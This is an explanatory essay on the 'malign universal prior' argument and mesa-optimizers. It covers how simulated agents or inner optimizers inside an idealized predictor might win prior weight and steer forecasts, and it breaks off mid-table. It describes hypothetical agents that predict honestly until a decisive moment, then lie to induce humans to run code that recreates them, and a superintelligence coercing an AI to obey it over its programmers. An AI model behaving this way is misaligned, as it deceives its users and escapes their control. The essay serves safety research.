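# Could a powerful predictor come to contain agents that steer its predictions?

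## What does it mean for a predictor to contain an agent?

A predictor is a system that assigns probabilities to what it will observe next, given what it has observed so far. A weather model is a predictor, and so is a language model during pretraining, when engineers train a network to predict the next piece of text in a large fixed collection. Since about 2016, some AI safety researchers have doubted that very powerful predictors would keep to the modest role they seem to have, which is to output forecasts and leave people to decide what to do with them. The best way to forecast a complicated world may be to run, or search over, processes that pursue their own goals. Such a process might then choose forecasts for their effects and aim for accuracy only as a means to its goals.

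The worry has been stated most precisely for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and that no computer can run. There is a separate, more practical dispute about whether any of it applies to neural networks. Both disputes depend on what it means for a predictor to "contain" an agent, and people have used "contain" to mean several quite different things.

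### Prediction as a weighted vote

Suppose a predictor has seen the bits 0101 and must give odds on the next one. Let it consider only three programs, each of which prints a stream of bits that starts with 0101. (The lengths are invented.)

- Program A, 10 bits long, alternates 0 and 1 forever. It predicts 0.
- Program B, 13 bits long, prints 01 twice and then nothing but 1s. It predicts 1.
- Program C, 14 bits long, repeats the block 01011. It also predicts 1.

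Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from. The predictor gives each one a weight of 2 to the minus its length, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 16 : 2 : 1. It therefore assigns a probability of 16/19, about 84%, to 0 and the remaining 16% to 1. If the next bit is 0, the predictor discards B and C, which predicted 1. If the next bit is 1, it discards A, and B and C then hold all the weight in the ratio 2 : 1, although they started with less than a sixth of it. B and C disagree about the bit after that.

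Hypotheses may also give probabilities instead of flat yes-or-no answers. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets out the general rule, which in simplified notation is

$$w_{\text{new}}(i) = \frac{w_{\text{old}}(i)\; p_i(x)}{Z}$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ had given to the observed bit $x$, and $Z$ rescales the weights to sum to one. For example, if two forecasters start with equal weight and one gives rain a 90% chance while the other gives it 30%, their weights after it rains are 75% and 25%.

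This rule uses only a hypothesis's starting weight and its record of forecasts, so how a program computes its forecasts makes no difference. The whole argument about agents starts from this fact. For example, a program that simulates the atmosphere and a program that simulates a civilization whose members guess at the atmosphere's behavior get equal weight if they have the same length and have made the same forecasts.

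### The universal prior

Solomonoff's idea was to let every program vote. Fix a universal machine $U$, meaning a computer that can imitate any other computer when it gets the right instructions. It reads input bits one at a time and writes output bits one at a time, and it never takes back what it has written. The universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\,=\,x\ldots} 2^{-|p|}$$

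The sum runs over all programs $p$ that make the output of $U$ begin with $x$, where each program stops at the last input bit it needs for this, and $|p|$ is its length in bits. Equivalently, $M(x)$ is the probability that the output of $U$ begins with $x$ when fair coin flips supply its input. Mark Xu's essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates prediction with the same string as above. To get the probabilities for the bit after 0101, one computes $M(01010)$ and $M(01011)$ and rescales them to sum to one.

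Some authors write the prior as a mixture of predictors instead of a sum over programs. For instance, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) numbers all the predictors in a very broad class and gives the $i$-th one the weight $2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $i$. Sterkenburg collects results showing that, under suitable technical conditions, sums over programs and weighted mixtures yield the same family of priors, so we can use "programs" and "hypotheses" interchangeably.

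The description length of a string is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it on the chosen machine. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of about a thousand. Running time doesn't affect the weight. Xu points out that this makes for an odd notion of simplicity. A loop of $10^{100}$ steps can have a shorter description than a loop of 7,340,912 steps, because $10^{100}$ is easier to write down. Similarly, a program that simulates a whole universe from its first moment may be shorter than one that describes a single room in it.

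Description length also depends on the machine. A well-known theorem shows that if one machine can imitate another, switching between them changes every description length by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of the imitating program. But Sterkenburg warns that the constant is "not innocuous". For any particular string, the gap between two machines can be arbitrarily large, depending on which machines one picks. Different machines therefore give different universal priors, and a program with negligible weight in one may have a great deal in another.

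No computer can carry out this kind of prediction. Sterkenburg gives a short proof based on a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose some computable predictor eventually got every computable sequence right. Then one could write a program that runs this predictor at each step and prints a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program prints it, but the predictor never settles on it. So every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. The universal prior converges on every computable sequence, so it cannot be computable.

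Approximation is of limited help. We can run all programs side by side and add the weight of each one when it turns out to print $x$, which gives an estimate of $M(x)$ that only rises towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio of two such sums, and the estimate of a ratio can move up or down. It eventually converges, but we can't tell at any finite stage how far it still is from the true value.

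Theorists care about this unusable predictor because its total error can exceed that of any computable rival by no more than a fixed amount. This holds because the mixture gives some weight to every computable hypothesis. Sterkenburg argues that the provable guarantees come entirely from this inclusiveness, and that it is unclear what the preference for short programs adds. The same inclusiveness means that the mixture includes agents, because some programs simulate worlds that contain minds.

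### Three ways to contain an agent

The mildest claim is that a predictor of people must model agents. To forecast what someone will type next, a predictor needs some representation of what she knows and wants. Xu lists several programs that could make this forecast. One simulates the typist and her surroundings, another simulates the whole Earth, and another simulates the universe from the beginning of time and then picks out her keyboard. Each program contains an agent, but each is still an honest hypothesis, one that predicts the data by modelling what really produces it, with no aim of influencing anyone. The typist may be scheming and may type lies, but the forecast is still right because the program outputs what she would type. Acting on a faithful imitation of a dangerous person can be dangerous, but the danger then comes from the person, and no one has distorted the prediction.

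The last program on Xu's list simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are themselves simulating ours, and it outputs what the typist does in their simulation. The inhabitants run that simulation, so they can choose what the program outputs. This literature calls them consequentialists, meaning processes that choose their outputs for their effects on the world. The term has nothing to do with the ethical theory. They might report the typist's keystrokes faithfully for years and then change one when doing so served them. Until then, their program would have the same record as one that never alters a keystroke, just as programs A and B above have the same record for four bits. The argument about the universal prior is about why such beings would do this and how they could get enough weight for it to matter.

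Jessica Taylor's 2017 post *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* gives a more concrete example of the same structure. An agent wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. It can reason about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. In some circumstances the aliens have good reason to supply a design that works, but they may also have reason to make the rocket carry robots that share the aliens' goals.

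People call a prior or a predictor "malign" when consequentialists of this sort can distort it, but they define the word differently. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a later post by a former sceptic, defines it as containing adversarial subagents. Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because a sum over all programs contains every adversary that a program can express, nearly all of them with tiny weights. "Malign" is best reserved for cases where the adversaries have enough weight to distort predictions for their own ends. Xu's summary of the argument makes three claims: many of the programs contain agents with preferences, those agents will try to influence the prior, and they will succeed. Even if the first claim is true, the prior could still be harmless.

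A trained network does not openly hold a vote among programs. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors, ends with a single setting of those weights, and the resulting network might itself be a planner. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. This definition depends on how the system works, so useful behaviour alone does not make something an optimizer. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because its designer searched for a good design, but does no searching itself. When training produces a network that does search, they call the training procedure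 the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer. "Inner optimizer" is a common alternative, often used slightly more loosely for any search with its own objective that training has produced inside a network.

The learned objective need not match the one used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent trying to reach the door and an agent trying to reach something red would score the same throughout training, but they would behave differently if the doors were blue and some other object were red. This is the same problem as in the 0101 example, but with objectives instead of bit strings.

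A predictor can contain an inner optimizer without being malign. For example, a language model that searched through possible readings of an ambiguous sentence for the most probable one would meet the definition but be harmless. An inner optimizer is dangerous only if its objective concerns the world outside the network and accurate prediction serves that objective only temporarily. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described such a system in *Open question*, a post about whether the smallest circuit that does a given task could hide one. Before each forecast, the system works out whether predicting well serves its objective, and as long as it does, its forecasts look like any other predictor's. Christiano hoped that the smallest circuit would not contain such a system, because a smaller circuit could skip this deliberation and always try to predict well, which would also remove any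 chance of it deciding otherwise.

So modelling people is harmless in the relevant sense, while consequentialist hypotheses and inner optimizers could each make predictions malign, for different reasons. If consequentialists dominate the universal prior, the problem lies in ideal prediction itself. A system with the best possible prediction score would have to do something close to inference with that prior, so even perfect training would reproduce the problem. An inner optimizer with its own aims is a problem with the training process, which selected for accuracy and produced a system that predicts accurately to serve those aims. Evidence about one problem is therefore weak evidence about the other. Gradient descent could still produce planners even if the universal prior were proved benign, and a thorough search that found no planners in today's networks would not help settle whether Solomonoff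 induction is malign.

### Where the idea came from

The confusion has a history, because the idea has two roots and for a while both went under one name.

The older source of the idea is a comparison with evolution. On 31 December 2003 the computer engineer Wei Dai sent a message headed "'friendly' humans?" to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligent machines. Dai asked why humans don't reliably act to spread their genes. Dai's explanation was that evolution gave people hardwired desires and a readiness to absorb philosophies that favour having children, but neither kept working. Birth control let people satisfy the desires without having children, and from the printing press onwards rival ideas spread too fast for the old philosophies to keep their influence. Dai expected a superintelligence to get past its makers' built-in constraints just as easily. Dai later reposted the message as *my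 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for ai*, remarking that it had gone mostly unnoticed and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, had probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, reinvented the idea and named it in *Optimization daemons*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital. He wrote it "probably in 2016", according to the short history in LessWrong's *Optimization daemons*. The article's general thesis is that a system under enough optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer itself. Its main example is natural selection, which optimized DNA for replication and at one point produced brains that did their own planning. For a long time, the brains' goals correlated fairly well with reproduction. Then people began to share their thoughts, their abilities grew very fast, and the correlation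 broke down. The article calls humans "daemons" of natural selection. It also lists conditions under which daemons should not appear. The first is that the optimization pressure is too weak to create them, which seemed true of every AI system at the time.

The other root is a remote attack that doesn't involve training. Yudkowsky (2016) described it in March of that year in *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, and credited Christiano with spotting the problem. A faraway superintelligence simulates so many copies of an AI that the AI's most likely explanation of its own sense data is that it is one of the copies. The superintelligence can then shape what the AI believes about its surroundings. No signal has to cross the distance, because the direct harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence. Late in 2016, Christiano applied similar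 reasoning to the universal prior in a blog post. He argued that consequentialists in simple universes were probably its largest component whenever someone used it for an important decision. Xu later developed that post's argument in an essay.

In the February 2017 post about alien rocket designers, Taylor called the aliens "daemons" and said the post mostly restated Christiano's points. By then, people were using "daemon" for both a brain produced by natural selection and a civilization simulated by a program that nobody had trained.

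Hubinger and colleagues replaced "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer" because they thought the old term potentially misleading. It had come out of discussions of humans and evolution and carried human associations. "Mesa" is the opposite of "meta", so a meta-optimizer sits a level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer a level below. They also stressed that a mesa-optimizer is a network that implements an optimization process, not a subagent that has emerged inside a network. The term caught on, and LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* now lists "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons" as its predecessors. The paper kept evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and said the comparison would not survive intense scrutiny. Evolution is an example of selection for one thing producing a planner that wants another, but one example isn't enough to establish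 how often that happens, and natural selection was never training anything to predict. The new definition also excludes the universal prior. A base optimizer finds a mesa-optimizer by searching, whereas Solomonoff induction keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data instead of searching for one.

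## How could agents inside the universal prior steer its predictions?

In Christiano's 2016 argument, the agents live in universes that short programs simulate, and nobody trains or selects them. A program keeps its weight in the universal prior only while its output matches the data, so the agents can influence predictions only by predicting well. A short way of predicting a keyboard on Earth could involve simulating a civilization somewhere else. This sounds perverse, but something similar happens in ordinary programming.

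### Why the shortest program may take a detour

In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu invents a programming language called python^10. It is Python with an extra rule that the programmer must type every letter and digit outside quoted text ten times in a row. The computer deletes any letter or digit repeated fewer than ten times, shrinks each run of ten to a single copy, and runs the result as normal Python. The obvious program for printing "Hello, world!" repeats each letter of "print" ten times and is 67 characters long. But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as code, and the rule doesn't apply inside quotes. A programmer can type "exec" with each letter repeated ten times, put a normal Python program in quotes after it, and print the same greeting in 66 characters.

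The saving is only one character here, but it grows quickly with the length of the program. The "exec" wrapper adds a fixed 44 characters, and each letter or digit inside it takes one character instead of ten. Leaving punctuation aside, a program with a thousand letters and digits shrinks from 10,000 characters to 1,044. Nearly all the shortest python^10 programs are therefore Python programs in a wrapper. If Python had no "exec", the shortest way to do anything complicated would be to write an interpreter for some other language and write the rest of the program in that language. Xu applies this to security. If python^10 had a safety property that Python lacks, its shortest programs wouldn't have that property, because the code inside the wrapper would be ordinary Python.

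In the universal prior, the universal machine corresponds to python^10, and a simulated universe full of intelligent beings corresponds to "exec". The analogy is loose in one respect. The programmer supplies the text that "exec" runs, and that text counts towards the program's length. The inhabitants of a universe get no such text, so they have to work out for themselves which data to predict, and they have their own reasons for predicting it.

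Xu's four ways to predict what a person types show where a detour might save bits. A program that simulates a universe has to specify its laws, its starting state and an output channel, which is the rule by which the program reads bits out of that universe as its predictions. So its length is roughly

$$|p| \approx \ell_{\text{laws}} + \ell_{\text{start}} + \ell_{\text{output}}$$

Simulating only the typist and her surroundings allows a simple output channel, because the simulation is built around her, but the starting state must describe her brain and room in detail. Simulating the whole Earth means describing a planet and then finding her on it. Simulating our universe from its beginning needs only a simple starting state, and Xu thinks this may well be the shortest of the three. However, the output channel must then pick out one keyboard from everything in the cosmos, which is probably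 very complicated.

The fourth program, which simulates another universe, may need fewer bits if that universe has simpler laws. It may also need fewer bits to specify the output channel, because the inhabitants can find the typist themselves and the program only has to specify where to read their answer. Their search could take an extremely long time, but running time doesn't affect a program's weight in the universal prior.

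### The argument step by step

Christiano's argument is a story about what such inhabitants would do. Each step depends on something that could turn out false.

1. A short program simulates a vast universe with simple laws. Christiano expected that Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of a computer, could produce physics rich enough for life with as few as two to four internal states. This was an educated guess. The exact number depends on the model of computation.
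2. Life evolves somewhere in that universe, acquires goals, and spreads until it controls a good deal of its surroundings. The former sceptic Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, points out that the life really does have to evolve. If the program had to spell out a mind, it would be simpler to point straight at our predictor. Evolution probably also has to be fairly quick, since picking out a very late moment may take too many bits.
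3. The inhabitants work out their own physics and see that a short program could generate their universe. They then estimate which output channels would be simplest to specify. They must be able to finish this science, and to control at least some of the simple channels.
4. They ask who in other universes relies on the universal prior for important decisions. This takes a lot of computing power. It also takes beings who care about places they can never visit, and somebody for them to find.
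5. Through the channels they control, they send accurate predictions of the data that one of these users is collecting. They must be able to reproduce the user's data closely, which is hard to imagine unless the user's universe is itself computable.
6. At a decisive moment they send a false prediction. They gain from it only if the user acts on the forecast before finding out that it was wrong, and can't easily undo the result.

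The timing in the last step follows from the rule for updating weights. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an engineer asks the predictor whether new code is safe to run, and programs containing such agents hold 90% of the weight. The agents' programs give "safe" a 99% chance and the honest hypotheses give it 1%, so the combined forecast is 89% that the code is safe. If the code turns out to be unsafe, the agents' share of the weight falls from 90% to about 8%. Because a lie uses up most of the influence the agents gained by telling the truth, they have good reason to wait and lie about a decision they care about a great deal.

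Xu's admittedly contrived example of such a decision is the choice of which program to write and run next. Beings elsewhere would like us to write programs that share their values. In the most extreme case, they could get us to write a program that recreates them, giving them a foothold in our universe.

The agents might also use threats. In Wyeth's version, the predictor's users worry that they are living in a simulation, so they avoid whatever they guess the simulators would punish. The distant superintelligence that Yudkowsky described could exploit a related weakness in AI systems whose goals refer to the causes of their sense data. A designer may tell an AI to obey whoever causes the keystrokes it receives, meaning the programmers. If the AI comes to believe that it lives in the superintelligence's simulation, it would conclude that the superintelligence causes the keystrokes, and obey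 it instead.

### Finding a channel that nobody inside can see

Agents inside a universe could influence a program's output by changing the part of the universe that the program reads. Xu gives an example from our own universe. The universal prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. By moving iron to and from the Moon, our descendants could make this program output any sequence of 1s and 0s they liked. This would be a waste of effort, because the program is long and has hardly any weight in the prior.

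A sensible civilization would look for channels with short descriptions. The Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. Cells that were on at the start are easier to specify than other cells, and reading a cell directly is simpler than reading it and reversing the answer. Inhabitants of such a grid would therefore try to control the area around the cells that started on. They could use many channels at once and favour those that are easier to control. Because a channel's weight falls steeply as its description gets longer, a few small regions might give them most of the available influence.

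Agents can't control some of the simplest channels, because a program that reads a cell from the first tick onwards will have printed an enormous number of bits before any life exists. But a program can instead start reading at a very late tick, provided the tick's number is easy to write down. Christiano also pointed out that honest hypotheses have the same problem of specifying a start time. A program that predicts a camera in our universe has to specify when the camera starts recording, which is no simpler than specifying when to start reading a civilization's output.

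Speed can also be an obstacle, because a rule that reads a cell at every tick leaves no time to simulate the Earth between bits. Xu suggests that the inhabitants could work out all their predictions before broadcasting them. If their physics doesn't allow anyone to control a cell that quickly, they would have to use the simplest channel they can control.

The inhabitants also can't see the output, because the machine writes its predictions outside the simulated universe and nothing inside changes when it does. However good their physics, they can never observe which output rule the program uses, or whether there is one.

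Christiano's answer was that the agents don't need to know which output rule is used. In a later discussion he imagined our own descendants discovering that a Turing machine with 22 states could generate all of physics. They list plausible output rules and try to control whatever those rules might read. For example, they run particle experiments at energies that nothing in nature has reached, or write their message in clumps of matter the size of stars. They never get any feedback, and most of their guesses are wrong. But the universal prior includes a program for each way of pairing their universe with an output rule. The programs for pairings they guessed wrong print junk and drop out as soon as it fails to match the data, while the programs for pairings they guessed right remain.

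In the simplest case, a wrong guess about how a signal will be read can reduce a civilization's weight only slightly. For any rule that reads a signal as 1, there is another of about the same length that reads it as 0. If a civilization broadcasts 0101, half of the programs that read its signal will print 1010, and the predictor will discard them. Losing half the weight is equivalent to adding one bit to the program's length. An honest program that reads a camera has the same one-bit penalty, because a rule can invert a camera's signal too.

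Christiano's answer does not settle how the combined weight of all the channels that a civilization could control compares with the weight of the one channel that reads the real camera.

### Why would they bother?

The inhabitants also need a motive, and Wyeth suspects that caring so much about other mathematically possible universes may be a philosophical mistake. Christiano's argument works even if the motive is rare. If one civilization in a thousand tries to influence the universal prior, then picking out a universe where this happens takes about ten more bits than picking out any inhabited universe. The extra ten bits are a disadvantage, but a small one if the rival descriptions are thousands of bits long.

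Simulating other universes also takes computing power that the inhabitants could use for things they value at home. Xu replies that the amount needed is more or less fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large. The simulation would need more computing power if a user's choices depended on fine details of history, because it would have to be very precise.

A harder problem is that nobody can compute the universal prior. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this in 2024, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. Beings inside a computer program can't use the prior in the strict sense or simulate anyone else using it, so it is unclear what they are doing when they search for universes where people use it. Christiano had in mind systems that reason about the prior in the abstract and act on their best guess about what it would predict. The agents could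 look for such systems, but the argument then depends on how good those guesses are.

Civilizations with different goals might also push a decision in opposite directions. If their efforts cancel out, none of them has a reason to try. But Xu thinks that a single simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior, and that civilizations with different values will often care about different decisions. Even if a hundred equally strong civilizations did compete over a decision, each could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the resources on average. This works only if they all keep to the arrangement without being able to communicate.

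### How short is a universe with minds in it?

Xu tried to put numbers on the length of a program that contains such agents, using the Game of Life as the universe.

| Item | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes, perhaps nearer 4 | Working programs in very compact languages |
| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | A guess that an 8-by-8 block of cells is enough |
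| Rule for sampling a cell | 2 bytes | A guess |
| Total | about 16 bytes | The sum of the above |
| Reasonable range for the total | 10 to 1,000 bytes | A guess |
| Observations to condition on | about a megabyte | A guess |

Only the figure for the rules is based on programs that people have written, and it varies with the programming language. Xu lists versions of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes and uses the shortest, arguing that agents will concentrate on users whose machines happen to allow a short description of the agents' universe.

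The estimate's boldest guess is that at least one 8-by-8 starting pattern leads to intelligent life. A block of that size has 64 cells and so about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ possible patterns. Xu, who claims no expertise here, mentions a pattern of 10 cells that grows forever and a pattern of 12 cells that copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game, but both are far simpler than a civilization that does physics.

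The range of 10 to 1,000 bytes is 80 to 8,000 bits, so a program at the short end has $2^{7920}$ times the weight of one at the long end.

The megabyte is supposed to cover everything the predictor would know by the time someone used it for an important decision, including the fact that they were using the universal prior and on which machine. Xu explained to a reader that the megabyte is the description length of these observations. By definition, no program much shorter than a megabyte can reproduce them, whether or not it contains agents. The 16 bytes are only the extra length the detour adds to the program, like the 44 characters of the "exec" wrapper. Xu's point is that the agents' program has nearly a million bytes left for details that would make its inhabitants care about this particular decision.

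The same reader objected that comparing the agents with the data themselves is a mistake, because the agents compete with the shortest honest explanation of the data. That seems right. The estimate makes it plausible that adding agents takes few bits, but an honest program may also have laws and a starting state that take few bits to specify. The comparison then depends on which of them can find the right data in fewer bits.

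### Mikulik's premise and conclusion

Vladimir Mikulik simplified the argument in a July 2018 post collected in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*. Mikulik's premise is that, for some strings, specifying a program containing a reasoner who decides to predict the string takes fewer bits than specifying the string's "intended generator". For a camera's signal, the intended generator is a simulation of our universe together with the place to read the camera. Mikulik concludes that programs containing reasoners supply most of the prior probability of those strings.

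This version leaves out evolution and alien physics. Mikulik treats Christiano's civilizations as one way to show that suitable reasoners exist, and allows for others. The claim also has to hold only for some strings, so a single kind of string would be enough to make it true.

But this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Let $S$ be the data our world will produce, and let $S'$ be a string that starts the same way and then departs from $S$ to suit the reasoner. Suppose, using invented lengths, that the shortest honest program for $S$ is 1,000 bits long, the shortest honest program for $S'$ is 1,500, and a program containing a reasoner who chooses $S'$ is 1,200. The premise holds for $S'$, and the reasoner has made $S'$ about $2^{300}$ times more probable. Yet $S$ is still $2^{200}$ times more probable than $S'$, so the forecast hardly changes. For the prior to be malign, the reasoner's program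 must be nearly as short as the shortest honest program for $S$. Mikulik thought that Christiano's civilizations, if they work as described, would achieve this for many strings.

Christiano argued that the agents' program doesn't have to specify the data stream they target. The agents can list the streams they would like to influence and pick one at random. If the list has a million streams, specifying any particular one takes about twenty bits, however complicated the stream is. He was replying to the objection that the agents must know what data a user has seen in order to trick that user, and that specifying this data seems to take as many bits as specifying $S$ directly.

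Mikulik still had a doubt about motive, similar to nostalgebraist's. Hardly anyone would ever act on the true universal prior, and reasoners who realized this would have little reason to spend resources on influencing it.

### Does turning malign make a program longer?

One objection is that an honest predictor should always outweigh a program that predicts the first $N$ bits correctly and then gives false predictions. The second program needs everything the honest predictor needs, plus an instruction to switch at bit $N$, so it is longer and has less weight. If this objection were right, most of this discussion would be unnecessary.

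The objection is sound for programs that contain the switch as an instruction. Xu answers that the agents' programs contain no such instruction. They specify some laws, a starting state and an output channel, and the inhabitants later decide to predict well for a while and then lie. A program for the Game of Life has no line about gliders, the small patterns that move across the grid, but gliders appear when it runs. In the same way, a plan to deceive can appear in a universe without making the program that generates it any longer. A programmer who wanted the inhabitants never to lie would probably have to add something to overrule them, which would make the honest version longer.

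This is also why Christiano's hope about the smallest circuit doesn't apply to the universal prior. A circuit needs hardware for every step of its deliberation, but a program's length doesn't depend on how many steps it runs for, so the inhabitants can deliberate for a billion years without making the program longer.

The turn still carries a small penalty. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* notes that a full account of a manipulated simulation has to say when the simulators intervene. The program need not state the moment, but different civilizations will choose different moments. If a thousand moments are equally tempting, only about a thousandth of the agents' weight supports a lie at any one of them, a penalty of about ten bits. Wyeth adds that moments with short descriptions must become rarer over time, because the number of short descriptions is limited. A predictor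 that kept observing without any intervention would eventually learn that it was not in that kind of simulation, but Wyeth thinks the possibility of one could influence its predictions for many years first.

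## Would such agents outweigh the honest hypotheses?

Until the agents lie, their program and an honest one make the same forecasts, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. A program 10 bits shorter than its rival has about a thousand times the weight, and one 30 bits shorter has about a billion times. Nobody knows most of the numbers needed for this comparison, and people who have tried to estimate them disagree by dozens of bits, which is enough to change which program has more weight.

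### What each program has to specify

An honest program for a camera on Earth has to specify the laws and starting state of our universe and then point to the camera. The agents' program has to specify the laws and starting state of their universe, and an output channel. Two more costs depend on what the inhabitants do. Only some civilizations will try to influence the prior, and those that try will imitate many data streams, of which ours is only one. In symbols,

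$$\ell_{\text{honest}} = \ell_{\text{laws}} + \ell_{\text{pointer}}$$

$$\ell_{\text{agents}} = \ell'_{\text{laws}} + \ell_{\text{channel}} + \ell_{\text{motive}} + \ell_{\text{choice}}$$

where "laws" includes the starting state. The agents have $2^{\,\ell_{\text{honest}}-\ell_{\text{agents}}}$ times the weight of the honest program. If the two universes are about equally simple, the laws cancel out. The agents then win if the channel, the motive and the choice together take fewer bits than a pointer to the camera.

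Charlie Steiner, who initially thought that the agents would lose, tried to estimate how long an honest hypothesis would be for a lifetime of sensory data. At $10^7$ bits per second, eighty years of experience come to about $10^{16}$ bits. A program that described the Earth directly would have to give the states of some $10^{51}$ electrons, so it would be far longer than the data. A program that simulated the whole universe would be much shorter. Steiner guessed a few hundred bits for the universe and less than a few thousand for the design of a simple computer, so that the program can recognize one. The program then needs an index that picks out one such computer.

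The length of that index depends on physics. A reader of Steiner's estimate pointed out that the observable universe contains about $10^{185}$ Planck volumes, the smallest volumes that physicists usually consider, so about 600 bits can name any place in it and another 200 or so can name a moment. Steiner replied that this works in a classical universe, but that in a quantum universe the index must also specify which branch of history the computer is on, which could take far more bits. The agents need some of these extra bits too, because to imitate our camera they have to guess how the chance events it recorded turned out. Each fair coin flip in the data adds one bit to both programs.

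### The anthropic update

A civilization can't predict every data stream well, because probabilities sum to one and making some streams more probable makes others less probable. But the agents care only about streams on which somebody will base an important decision, and will do so using a version of the universal prior that favours the agents' universe. If the agents ignore all other streams, they gain weight on these, and this gain is called the anthropic update.

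The post *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* identifies the update as a problem for Solomonoff induction and describes a prediction worth influencing. Someone will spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and people ask the predictor now what this person will say at the end. They can act on the answer a year before they can check it.

If the agents care about a fraction $f$ of all streams, concentrating on those multiplies the weight of each by $1/f$, a gain of $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that suits a given civilization, which gives about 20 to 30 bits. Xu also guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to care about, which adds another 10 bits, for a total of 30 to 40. Christiano once used one in a quadrillion as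 an example for importance, which would add 50 bits instead of 10.

The agents can work out which machines suit them by studying their own physics. In Christiano's story, our descendants have found the small Turing machine that generates their universe. They have also simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations and learned that perhaps one in a million defines the universal prior with Turing machines. They therefore target those civilizations and gain 20 bits.

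But a civilization that concentrates on one universe in a million leaves all the others alone, so a particular user is in danger only if some civilization suits that user's machine. Steiner's first intuition was therefore that, whichever machine people use, the complicated worlds to be targeted far outnumber the simple worlds that could manipulate them. Xu answers that a single suitable civilization is enough. Its universe only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict our data equally well. This makes the condition easier to meet, but someone still has to show that such a civilization exists for the machine in question.

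### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that each universe takes 300 bits to specify, pointing to the camera takes 150, and pointing to the agents' output channel takes 70. Suppose also that one civilization in a thousand tries to use that channel. The table gives the totals with and without an anthropic update of 40 bits, the top of Xu's range.

| Item | Honest program | Agents with the update | Agents without it |
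|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Pointer to the camera | 150 | – | – |
| Output channel | – | 70 | 70 |
| Motive | – | 10 | 10 |
| Choice of our data stream | – | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 450 | 430 | 470 |

Without the update, the honest program has about a million times the agents' weight, so they hardly affect the forecast. The update reverses that ratio and gives the agents control of the forecast. The only difference is 40 bits, or five bytes, in the choice of data stream. Xu's range for the length of a program containing such agents, 10 to 1,000 bytes, is almost two hundred times as wide.

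The same reversal would happen if the output channel took 110 bits instead of 70. Two people who know the argument well have disagreed at length about how many bits it takes.

### How well can the inhabitants guess the output rule?

In a line-by-line response to Christiano's blog post, the AI researcher Michael Cohen pictured the universal machine as having work tapes, which hold the simulated universe, and a separate write-only output tape. The instructions for the output tape are independent of those for the work tapes. In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 separate output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or write nothing. There are therefore $3^{80}$ possible sets of output instructions, so specifying one set takes about 127 bits.

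The inhabitants never see the output, so a cell that looks special to them is no more likely than any other to affect it. Cohen concluded that intelligence and effort can't help in such a case, and that a civilization building beacons at special-looking places is guessing blindly.

Christiano had already argued that the agents can guess many rules at once and let the predictor discard the wrong ones. In his reply to Cohen, he compared their guesses with the honest alternative, a rule that reads the signal of a camera on Earth. None of the $3^{80}$ rules does this. Such a rule would need many extra internal states to find a particular piece of a particular hard drive on a moving planet. Suppose, Christiano said, that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of the longer rules read the camera, while $2^{-600}$ of them read the highest-energy events in the universe, which a civilization could arrange. The agents'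 guess would then almost certainly be wrong about any given rule, but they would still be 400 bits ahead of the rules that read the camera. They can also ignore rules that nobody could control.

Cohen conceded that the inhabitants do know one thing about the output: it has a fairly short description given their world. If they write a string somewhere, they make it slightly more likely to appear in the output. So Cohen no longer held that they were completely ignorant, only that their control would be very weak and imprecise.

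Cohen then argued that agents who imitate the data of many users must also single out the camera on Earth, so both they and the honest hypothesis must specify it in some form. On this view, the agents should instead be compared with a short program that makes the anthropic update by itself. The program would search through possible universes, find the data streams that people use with the universal prior to make important decisions, and output one of them at random. It would get the same advantage as the agents without containing anyone who might lie.

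Christiano argued in the original post that such a program would be long, because describing a version of the universal prior within that same version usually takes far more bits than describing a simple universe. Cohen answered that the agents face the same overhead, and during the exchange gave rough estimates for both sides.

| What has to happen or be specified | Cohen's range (bits) | Cohen's best guess (bits) |
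|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 10–50 | 18 |
| The machine has not printed anything yet | 10–30 | 18 |
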